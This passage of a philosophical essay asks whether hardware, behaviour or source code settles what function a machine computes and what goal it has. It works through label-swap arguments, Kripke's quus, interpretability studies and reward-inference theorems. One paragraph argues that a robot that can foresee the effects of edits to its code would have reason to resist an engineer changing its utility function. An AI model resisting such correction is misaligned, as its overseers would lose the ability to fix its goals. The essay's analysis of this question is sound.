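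The same thing happens to a circuit that outputs the larger of two four-digit binary numbers. If the robot's scores are 7 and 6, the circuit receives 0111 and 0110 and outputs 0111. With the labels swapped, the same voltages read 1000 and 1001 going in and 1000 coming out. The circuit has received 8 and 9 and returned 8, the smaller. Swapping the labels turns every number *n* into 15 − *n*, and

$$15 - \max(a, b) = \min(15 - a,\; 15 - b)$$

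so a device that finds the maximum under one labelling always finds the minimum under the other. The wheels turn the same way in either case, and the robot fetches the near box.

Some circuits are immune to the swap. An inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, remains an inverter. So does the unit that adds one column of a binary sum, if it takes two digits and a carry from the previous column. Given 1, 1 and 0, it writes 0 and carries 1. With the labels swapped, it receives 0, 0 and 1, writes 1 and carries 0, which is also correct. Logicians call such functions self-dual, and Fresco and colleagues note that any circuit built only from self-dual parts is self-dual too. But such functions are rare. Among functions of *n* binary inputs with one binary output, the proportion is

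$$p_n = \frac{2^{2^{n-1}}}{2^{2^n}}$$

A quarter of Boolean functions with two inputs stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped in the inputs and output, and all four of these functions ignore one input. With five inputs, the share is 1 in 65,536. Making a circuit more complex therefore does not generally settle which function it computes.

Swapping the labels changes how we read the robot's arithmetic more than how we read its goal. An observer who swaps them reads 8 for the near box and 9 for the far pallet, sees the robot choose the lower number, and can sensibly conclude that the numbers are costs. A robot that maximises points and one that minimises 15 minus the points rank every pair of trips the same way, so the two observers have described the same preference in different notation. They would disagree about the goal only if the second observer insisted on calling the numbers utilities,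 and so had to say that the robot reliably chooses what it values least. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour faces this problem of a reversed goal paired with a reversed way of choosing, and the labels alone do not create it. The swap does show that the number 7 and the operation of maximising are in the hardware only relative to a convention for reading it.

Observers can also disagree about how to group voltages. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from Shagrir in which a device distinguishes low, middle and high voltages. It gives a high output for two high inputs, a low output for two low inputs and a middle output otherwise. Someone who groups middle with high will find that it computes OR, while someone who groups middle with low will find that it computes AND. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers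 have been treating two distinct phenomena as one, and that only one of them involves grouping physical states. The robot's gates settle into just two voltage ranges with a gap between them, which rules out regrouping but still leaves the swap open.

### Looking beyond the gate

Shagrir thinks that what a system's states represent helps to determine what it computes. He and Bechtel hold that the wider environment determines what a mechanism needs to compute. Suppose that the gate is part of an alarm, where one high input means an open door, the other means an open window, and a high output means a siren. The siren sounds only if both are open. Swapping 0 and 1 does not change that, so the task settles what the gate does in the building, although convention still decides which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1. But as Fresco and colleagues say, this reply needs a theory of what makes a voltage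 represent a door, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The reply also makes the function depend on more than the hardware.

Joe Dewhurst avoids representation by identifying the computation with specific physical properties, such as the actual input and output voltages. The gate then computes one function, from voltages to voltages, and there are no labels to swap. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure would then compute different functions, as would two electrical AND gates with different voltage ranges. An AND gate and an OR gate could even compute the same function, since one physical device can serve as either. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who has also criticised the proposal, separates the question of whether two systems are computationally equivalent from whether they count as the same for the purpose of individuating computations.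 Dewhurst's answer gives the robot a definite function, but the wrong sort of function, because a robot with the same code compiled for a chip with different voltages would compute a different one.

Fresco and colleagues accept that there is often no fact about which function a device computes in isolation, but they don't see this as a problem that needs solving. They suggest that brains may exploit it by using one structure for several tasks. One of their examples is a box that receives 2 and 3 and outputs 5. The box adds its inputs, but if the numbers are logarithms to base 10, it has multiplied 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. They argue that a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects is ambiguous in the same way. To find out whether the neuron adds or multiplies, a scientist has to look beyond its own inputs and outputs, for example at neighbouring structures.

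This advice works quite well for the robot. The circuit that finds the larger score fits both labellings equally well, but it gets its numbers from an adder. The adder's column units also work the same way under either labelling, but engineers fix the first unit's carry input at low. Under the usual labelling, this input is 0, and the adder turns 3 and 4 into 7. Under the other, it is 1, and the adder turns 12 and 11 into 8, because it adds an extra 1 and drops anything beyond four binary digits. The usual labelling gives a simpler account of the adder, and we can then apply it consistently to the rest of the chip. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue more generally that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out a computation. Simplicity gives the physicist a good reason to choose one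 description, though Steiner could say that she is still making a choice.

Curtis-Trudel (2022) explains in *The (In)Determinacy of Computation* why the ambiguity worries philosophers. Computational explanation seems to need a single description at a time, but any system that has one seems to have many. One response is that a system computes a unique function relative to a way of labelling its states. This fits Wentworth's view that his phrase gets its level of description from his own model of the world. The programmer's model can also supply the labelling, since she wrote the utility function with the processor's usual conventions in mind.

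### Machines that break

Even with the labels fixed, a machine can fail to do what its designer meant. Suppose part of the robot's comparison circuit wears out, so that the circuit outputs the first score whenever both scores are 12 or more, even if the second is larger. Its behaviour now exactly fits the function "the larger number, or the first number if both are at least 12". An engineer would say that the circuit computes the maximum and has a fault, but if the designer had wanted this other function, the circuit would be working correctly.

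Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a machine's hardware does not settle which function it computes. He defined an operation, "quus", that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He then asked what makes it true that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 meant plus rather than quus. One answer is that the person could build a machine that embodies the intended rule. Kripke replied that any actual machine handles only finitely many numbers, and that its parts can melt or slip. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, which the machine alone does not determine.

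Asking what the machine would do if it never broke doesn't help, because one has to know which function it is supposed to compute before one can say which changes count as breaking. Chalmers's conditions don't help either, because they concern how the machine's parts actually affect one another, and the worn circuit satisfies them for the odd function. Error correction goes a little further. A memory that corrects a flipped digit by majority vote among three copies has its own standard for what the digit should be. But the voting circuit can wear out too, which raises the same question about that circuit.

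The robot's programmer can say that she meant the circuit to compute the maximum. This gives her a reason to repair it, but the standard of correctness comes from her intentions. Kripke's original puzzle was about people, and his sceptic argues that no fact about a person's past behaviour or state of mind settles whether they meant plus. If the sceptic is right, the programmer's intention is no more settled than the robot's function.

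### Networks that nobody programmed

No programmer chooses the algorithm that a trained neural network carries out. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between its neurons, which are simple units arranged in layers, until the outputs are right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that algorithm is, so in practice they have to face the question of what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm.

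Many of them use a successor to Chalmers's account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the physical system *L* and the computation *H* as causal models, whose variables one can change to see what follows. *L* implements *H* if there are suitable translations *τ* and *ω* such that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

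Here *i* is an intervention on *L*, such as forcing a neuron to a fixed value, *ω* gives the corresponding intervention on *H*, and *τ* translates the resulting state of *L* into a state of *H*. Intervening on *L* and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running *H*.

The answer depends largely on which translations one allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks whether its first two inputs match and whether its last two match, and then whether those two answers agree. A second circuit also checks whether the first two inputs match, but it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. A one-to-one translation turns the second circuit into the first, because the first answer and the final answer together determine whether the last two inputs match. Whether the system ever checks the last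 two inputs separately therefore depends on how one divides it into variables.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. For each, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. They also searched in reverse, taking two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had enumerated and looking for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The counts exclude interpretations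 that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR would add to them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation under the first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

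The 85 sub-networks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sub-network that can compute XOR alone may not be what produces the answer when the rest of the network is present. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They suggest that stricter criteria, which would have to account for every part of the network, might help.

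Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result that recalls Putnam's. They allow the translation to be any reversible function of the activity of a whole layer, so that a variable of the algorithm can correspond to a complicated pattern across all the neurons. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it:

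- the possible inputs are countable;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can, with suitable activity, produce every output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers only interventions that set a variable to a value that some input could have produced.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the last assumption is not always needed. They tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm under test picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With complex translations, the algorithm matched models with random, untrained connections in 100 percent of interventions,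 although such models cannot do the task. With linear translations, which only rotate or reflect the space of possible activity, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. In a separate test on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, complex translations produced matches of over 80 percent even before training. One algorithm stayed near 50 percent throughout, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the translations they used.

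Chalmers had already warned that letting each component correspond to an arbitrary pattern across the whole system would destroy the structure that made his automata hard to imitate. The complex translations do nearly that within each layer, so the theorem counts more against loose translations than against his own account, which requires components to correspond to separate regions. The experiments also suggest another safeguard, which is to test a translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation with one set of names and tested it with different ones, it failed. Putnam's mapping has the same weakness, since it doesn't cover the rock's states after 12:07.

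Restricting researchers to linear translations does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose this neuron is at −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the model's direction for grammatical number is at −1 for both. A linear translation can define a new variable that runs diagonally between the two. Copying its value from "woman" to "man" moves the gender neuron from −3 to 0 and the number direction from −1 to 2, which makes the model write "are". The translation has created the connection between gender and the verb, but the experiment makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. The paper reports that a standard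 search method finds such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Other work suggests that the ambiguity varies from case to case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. These circuits therefore differ in more than notation, unlike the maximum and minimum descriptions of the robot.

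The hardware goes further towards settling the function for the hard-coded robot that calculates its scores than for these networks. The robot's points per box and its scores have definite places in the machine, a simple rule translates their voltages into numbers, and the same rule works for sensor readings that nobody has tried yet. A physicist without the manual could discover all this and predict what would happen if she changed the points. She would still have to decide whether to call them points or costs, and she could not tell from the chip whether the programmer had meant to type a different number.

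## Can behaviour or source code show what the robot wants?

The physicist in the last section had to take the chip apart. It is usually easier to investigate what a machine wants, because people can watch it work and may be able to read its program. They can learn very little about its goal from watching it, and much more, though not everything, from reading the program.

### A robot that shoots at blue

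Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue part of the scene, and moves on. The program does nothing else. Anyone watching would say that the robot wants to destroy blue things, and might easily suppose that it is a surgical robot and that someone has dyed the cancer cells blue.

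Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and it does the same on every later visit. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would shoot the projector. Next he covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence does not change what the robot shoots, because the module has no control over the laser. The module can work out how projectors operate, and can even be ashamed of shooting the wrong colour, but the threshold still determines when the laser fires.

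An observer could still attribute a goal to the robot by saying that it minimises whatever looks blue to its current visual system, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot does not maximise or minimise anything and is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, that goal was the department's, and it was lost when programmers turned the goal into code. Steiner makes much the same argument about a thermostat, with blocked vents in place of the lens.

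One commenter concluded more narrowly that Alexander's robot has no goal because nothing in it ranks states of the world. Another said that its decisions do not depend on how they would affect the future. The program goes from a colour reading to a shot without predicting what the shot will do. The shelving robot, by contrast, predicts the result of each trip and ranks the trips by score. Alexander's example therefore shows that an observer can easily see a ranking where there is none, but not that a robot with a coded ranking lacks a goal.

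The reverse mistake is just as easy. In the discussion under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a second robot with the same behaviour as the first. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. This robot ranks outcomes and acts on that ranking, but someone who saw only the shots could not tell it from the first.

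Another objection was that concluding a robot has no goal because we can point to its program is like concluding it because we can point to its atoms. Alexander replied that by a goal he means a preference that stays the same in every context. A robot that really wanted to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to build cars. By that standard the shelving robot has no goal either, since it would let an engineer change its utility function from ten points per box to thirty. But it would allow the change because its world model covers only boxes and trips. If it could also predict the effects of edits to its code, the same utility function would give it a reason to resist, because after the edit it would choose the far pallet, which scores 6 by its present function, over the near box, which scores 7. Whether a robot meets Alexander's standard therefore depends partly on how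 much it knows.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how machines could learn human values, changes the robot's history instead. Suppose it learned its behaviour in training, by being rewarded for blasting blue objects. Then it looks more like a badly designed blue-minimiser than a machine that minimises nothing. Armstrong suggests that a better-designed robot might notice that the blue cells are mostly cancer cells, that some cancer cells are not blue, and that blasting too hard earns a low reward. It would infer that its reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer, become cautious, and ask its programmers. Armstrong says that none of this would happen unless someone designed it in, and a commenter doubts that anyone knows how to build several of the steps. In this version, the case for saying that the robot has a goal rests on its training, which an observer cannot see in its shots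 and may not find in its program.

### One policy, many pairs

Armstrong also helped to prove how little behaviour reveals. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe an agent with three mathematical objects. A policy *π* gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function *R* gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and so plays the part of a utility function. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality, habits and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if

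$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer in their setting already knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in states that never come up, so further watching cannot help.

The first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy *π*, because a planner could output *π* whatever the reward is. So without some assumption about the planner, the agent could want anything.

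The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and that one should prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing in question. They then point to three pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- a planner that always outputs *π*, with a reward of 0 for everything;
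- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever *π* does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever *π* does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can build any of these from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward to get *π*, then wrapping *π* in one of the three ways. So each of the three is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. The pair that people would call reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

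They do prove that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reward *R* from its opposite, −*R*. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, and its description is only about two minus signs longer.

These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. A language could be designed so that the reasonable pair is the single symbol "0" and everything else is enormously long. The proof needs a language that can briefly express operations such as "run this planner on this reward", and ordinary languages can.

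At least four pairs fit the shelving robot's choice of the near box (dividing the numbers by ten would bring them into the theorem's range without changing anything):

| Planner | Near box | Far pallet | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the highest | 7 | 6 | 0 | near box |
| take the lowest | −7 | −6 | 0 | near box |
| take the highest | 1 | 0 | 0 | near box |
| always fetch the near box | 0 | 0 | 0 | near box |

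The difference between the first two rows, which looked like one preference in two notations, is harmless as long as each reward stays with its planner. But people who want to infer a person's reward usually plan to give it to a more capable machine. Suppose the warehouse buys a new robot that always picks the action with the highest score, and copies one row of numbers into it. With the first row, the new robot fetches the near box. With the second, it stays where it is, since 0 is more than −7 or −6. With the third, it copies whatever the old robot did, including its mistakes, and with the fourth it has no preference. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss, and behaviour alone cannot rule that function out.

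The robot with the mistyped plus sign is ambiguous in the same way. It may like long trips and have a flawless planner, or it may dislike long trips and have a planner that gets one sign wrong.

Commenters on Armstrong's informal version of the argument thought he had made the problem look harder than it is. One had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he thought this example was enough to rule out the reversed reward and the empty one. Armstrong agreed that obvious constraints remove many candidates, but said a great many wrong ones remain. In his view, anyone who supplied enough examples to remove them all would in effect be writing the right reward function by hand. Another commenter suggested looking for a simple reward that the planner pursues effectively, then noticed that this tends to pick out by-products of what people do, such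 as increasing entropy.

People do judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. The theorem doesn't show that such assumptions are wrong, and anyone who assumes that the shelving robot takes the highest score can dismiss the second row.

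### Boxes or pictures of boxes

Even if we assume that an agent plans perfectly, we can't determine its goal from its behaviour. The thread in which Steiner and Wentworth argued also contains a short proof that behaviour cannot show whether an agent cares about latent variables or about its own observations and actions.

Let *u* be a utility function that depends on a latent variable, such as whether a box is really on the shelf. Let *a* be an action and *o* what the camera shows afterwards. Define a new utility function by averaging over everything the robot does not observe:

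$$u'(o, a) = E[u \mid o, a]$$

The expected utility of an action is then the same under both functions, because an average can be taken in two stages:

$$E[u \mid a] = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, E[u \mid o, a] = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u'(o, a)$$

An agent that maximises *u* and an agent that maximises *u′* therefore make the same choices, although *u′* has no term for the box.

Suppose the robot's camera shows a box on the shelf after 90 percent of trips to the near box. A box is really there 98 percent of the time when the camera shows one, and 18 percent of the time when it shows an empty shelf. The overall chance of success is still 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9. With ten points per box and two minutes per trip, the new function gives a trip 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 if it ends with a picture of a box and 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 if it ends with a picture of an empty shelf. The average is 0.9 × 7.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 7,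 the same score the near box had before.

The second robot has no more reason than the first to tape a photograph of a full shelf over its camera. *u′* takes the action into account as well as the camera image. Once the photograph is in place, the image carries no information about the box, so *u′* assigns this action −1, for no box and one minute spent taping. The first robot also assigns it −1. Learning doesn't distinguish the robots either, provided that *u′* covers the whole history of observations, because whatever they learn comes from those observations.

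An engineer with access to the programs can tell the two robots apart. If she changes the first robot's estimate of how reliable its camera is, its scores change but its ten points per box stay the same. The second robot's 7.8 and −0.2 were calculated from the old estimate, so she would have to calculate new utilities. Wentworth's phrase "the utility function I hard-coded" refers to a difference between the programs that can't be found by watching the robots.

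### What the source code adds

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does for every input. White-box knowledge covers the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also covers what the parts of the algorithm are, such as which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions. A commenter explained the distinction using software. Someone with black-box access can run a binary but cannot read it. With white-box access, she can step through the source code, but all the names are random strings. With structured white-box access, she also has the well-chosen names.

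Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, but an engineer who can read the code can see whether the shelving robot calculates its scores, looks them up in a table or always drives to the near box. She can also see whether its function takes boxes or pictures as input. Reading the code therefore rules out most of the explanations that fit the robot's behaviour.

The step from white-box to structured knowledge is harder. Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram of connected modules, erases the labels and shows that one can put them back in several ways. The labels "beliefs" and "preferences" can be swapped. Both can also be assigned to wires alone, with "action selector" covering everything else, which is again the planner that always outputs *π*. He thinks simplicity favours such degenerate labellings because they don't require specifying where one module stops and the next begins.

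The shortest description of what the shelving robot does may well be its program. In that case, the pair with a reward of 0 still contains the line that computes ten times the boxes minus the minutes, but as part of the planner. So the theorem is compatible with the robot having a utility function, but it shows that simplicity gives no reason to call that line the "reward" rather than some other part of the program.

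The code can give a reason to label one number a belief and another a preference. A robot that valued each box at 20 points instead of 10, but thought success half as likely, would also score the two trips at 7 and 6 (0.45 × 20 − 2 and 0.3 × 40 − 6). Nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them choose between these trips. But the code gives success a weight of 9 and failure a weight of 1, and divides by their sum, which is how one turns weights into probabilities. The case is stronger if the robot also revises the 9 and the 1 after each trip but never changes the 10. Armstrong proposes this kind of assumption, that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs, and says that enough such assumptions would exclude the degenerate labellings.

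A commenter argued that simplicity might help separate an agent's aims from its skills more than Armstrong allows. When two hockey teams change ends, someone who has described each team's aims and skills separately needs to change only the aims, while someone who has described only how the players move has to start again. The shelving robot supports this argument, since changing the ten to thirty changes its choices everywhere without altering the rest of the program. Armstrong replied that a division may be simple for people, who already have a theory of mind, but not for a machine without one, and that this needs testing.

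Armstrong also gives an example in which the complete algorithm is known but the reward is still unclear. An agent presses button 1. If an outsider presses a third button, the agent switches to button 2, and another press switches it back. After a large number of turns, the agent shuts off. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and the outsider is performing coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press button 2, and the outsider is freeing it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button it enjoys. A commenter asked why these three rewards should count as more natural than, for example, a constant one.

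Like Alexander's robot, this agent has no ranking in its program, so it is poor evidence about a robot that does. To adapt the example, suppose the shelving robot has a switch that replaces the ten points with thirty. The code shows exactly what happens when someone flips the switch, but not whether this gives the robot a new goal or interferes with its old one. A programmer who wanted the switch for busy days could have written the same lines as one who wanted it for testing.

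Names and comments in the code are good evidence of what the programmer meant, if she chose them carefully and kept them up to date, but much weaker evidence of what the machine does. Armstrong labels one of his modules "Tuna" to show that a label can go on anything. The careless programmer's disconnected function is still named "utility", although it has no effect on the robot's choices. An engineer can test a name by changing the value it stands for, as with the ten points per box, and this test works equally well even if every name is a random string.

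Names and comments in the source code mostly help readers find mistakes. If a comment reads "subtract a point per minute" and the line below it adds one, a reader has good reason to think the programmer made an error. Without the comment, the same line would suggest that the robot prefers long trips.

### Tests that grade attributions

Other researchers accept that several descriptions fit and try to measure how well each of them does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device description says how the system responds to each input. An agent description says what it is trying to achieve. If *M*<sub>d</sub> and *M*<sub>g</sub> are the probabilities that all the device descriptions together and all the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and the observer starts out undecided, then by Bayes' rule

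$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

"Agents and Devices" compares two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from the kind of cell in front and the previous move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more probable by odds of more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more probable by about 900 to one. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because getting there at all was difficult. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

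The most revealing case was a triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent description was overwhelmingly more probable under a model that lets agents change their goals, but the device description was overwhelmingly more probable under a model that doesn't. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and call their probability subjective. They also point out that if descriptions are penalised only for length, the possible devices include one that contains a general-purpose planner, so an agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of that planner's description. They suggest penalising computing time as well.

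By this test, the shelving robot would get different verdicts in different warehouses, even though its program is the same. If the near box is always the best choice, the very short rule "always fetch the near box" predicts the robot perfectly. If times, chances and pallet sizes vary a lot, the device description needs a long table of responses, while the agent description still needs only a rule for points and minutes.

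Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a related ratio. It divides the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put, since policies that pursue rewards tended to do so less often. They also trained a classifier to distinguish language models fine-tuned on one random word-piece per text from models fine-tuned on every word-piece, as a stand-in for sparse and dense rewards. It worked to some extent on a second dataset. That experiment detects a difference in training, which may or may not be related to goals. Neither experiment identifies which goal a system has.

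A test by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, starts from a particular utility function and asks how well it predicts the system's choices. For a single choice among *n* options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\beta} \; E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and *π*<sub>β</sub> is a model that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × the action's expected utility). *β* stands for competence. At 0 the model chooses at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The measure is the model's score at the *β* that predicts best, minus the score of a random guess.

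In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. They prove that doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. They also prove that random behaviour scores 0, and that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect.

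The robot's choice of the near box from three options scores ln 3, or 1.10, for the function that gives 7, 6 and 0, which is the maximum. For a function that counts only boxes, the expected values are 0.9, 1.2 and 0, and the same choice scores 0.09. So we can use the measure to reject a plausible wrong guess. But any function that ranks the near box highest also scores 1.10, and so does any function that ranks it lowest, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that pessimising a function can count as much as optimising it, and mention that one could give pessimisers a negative score. That would rule out the function that gives −7, −6 and 0, but not the one that gives 1, 0 and 0.

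*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that MacDermott's definition has conceptual and technical problems, that looking for goals in a model's internal states has its own problems, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

A theorem by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, gives some support to that pessimism. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, and pair it with a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that includes a success signal. The system counts as behaving like an agent with the corresponding goal and beliefs if no other behaviour would give a higher chance of at least one success. Every system meets this condition for some teleo-environment. For example, if success never depends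 on what the system does, any behaviour is optimal.

A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that a system meets this requirement for some teleo-environment exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. Any deterministic system meets it in an environment where success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system departs from what it actually does. A stone, a thermostat and the shelving robot are each uniquely optimal for such a goal. McGregor and colleagues say that this casts doubt on separating agents from non-agents by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

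In this framework, behaviour does not uniquely determine an agent's beliefs, just as it does not uniquely determine its goals. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step, which takes it to room X. If it fails, it enters room Y instead. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success if the agent is in X, and action B would bring a first success if it is in Y. Since only one success matters, the agent takes B. An observer can say that the agent is sure it is in Y, or that it thinks X is more likely but sees nothing left to gain there, and both descriptions fit everything the agent will ever do.

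McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't be used to judge which attribution is better, and they doubt that attributing to a system the goal of doing exactly what it does will ever explain much. The other tests could still be used to choose between attributions, based on how short a description is or how well it predicts.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also use the machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to act for reward without seeing the full state of the world. The observer assigns a set of beliefs to each internal state of the machine. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the beliefs assigned to that state must match what Bayes' rule gives, and the machine's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs. This is a much stricter requirement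 than matching outputs, because a single assignment has to work for every state and every input.

It is also too strict for most real machines because it requires exact updating. A robot that rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth after each trip could fail, even though it makes every decision using the utility function its programmer wrote. Passing also doesn't require the beliefs to be true. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal states influence a hidden world, although it can't influence the real one.

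## What in the world is the coded utility function about?

The shelving robot's utility function is a routine that multiplies one number by ten and subtracts another. The programmer meant the first number to stand for boxes, but the boxes themselves are not in the program. Identifying the routine as the utility function therefore doesn't settle what in the warehouse it is about. In his reply to Steiner, Wentworth applied the pointers problem to the programmer's concept of the hard-coded function. The problem arises equally for a concept in the robot's own world model, such as "box".

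### Caring about what one cannot observe

The agent in *The Pointers Problem* has a causal model, which is a set of variables *X* with arrows showing which variables influence which. It chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[u(X) \mid do(A = a)]$$

The notation *do*(*A* = *a*) means that the agent works out what would follow if it made *A* equal to *a*, as opposed to learning that *a* had happened. The shelving robot can be modeled with four variables. The trip *A* influences the number of minutes *T* and the number of boxes *B* that end up on the shelf, and *B* influences the camera image *C*. The robot observes *C*, but its utility function is 10*B* − *T*, so most of the points depend on *B*, a latent variable.

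An agent like this maximises expected utility and may never find out the actual utility. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removed the plaque at the last minute, you would have good reason to be unhappy, but you would never find out.

The function can even depend on variables that the agent never computes. If *u* is a sum *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + … and the agent's options affect only *X*₃, it can compare them using *f*₃(*X*₃) alone. The programmer could give the robot points for boxes in every warehouse the company owns, and the robot would choose its trips without estimating how many boxes the other warehouses hold. Wentworth thinks that, in much the same way, people value the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

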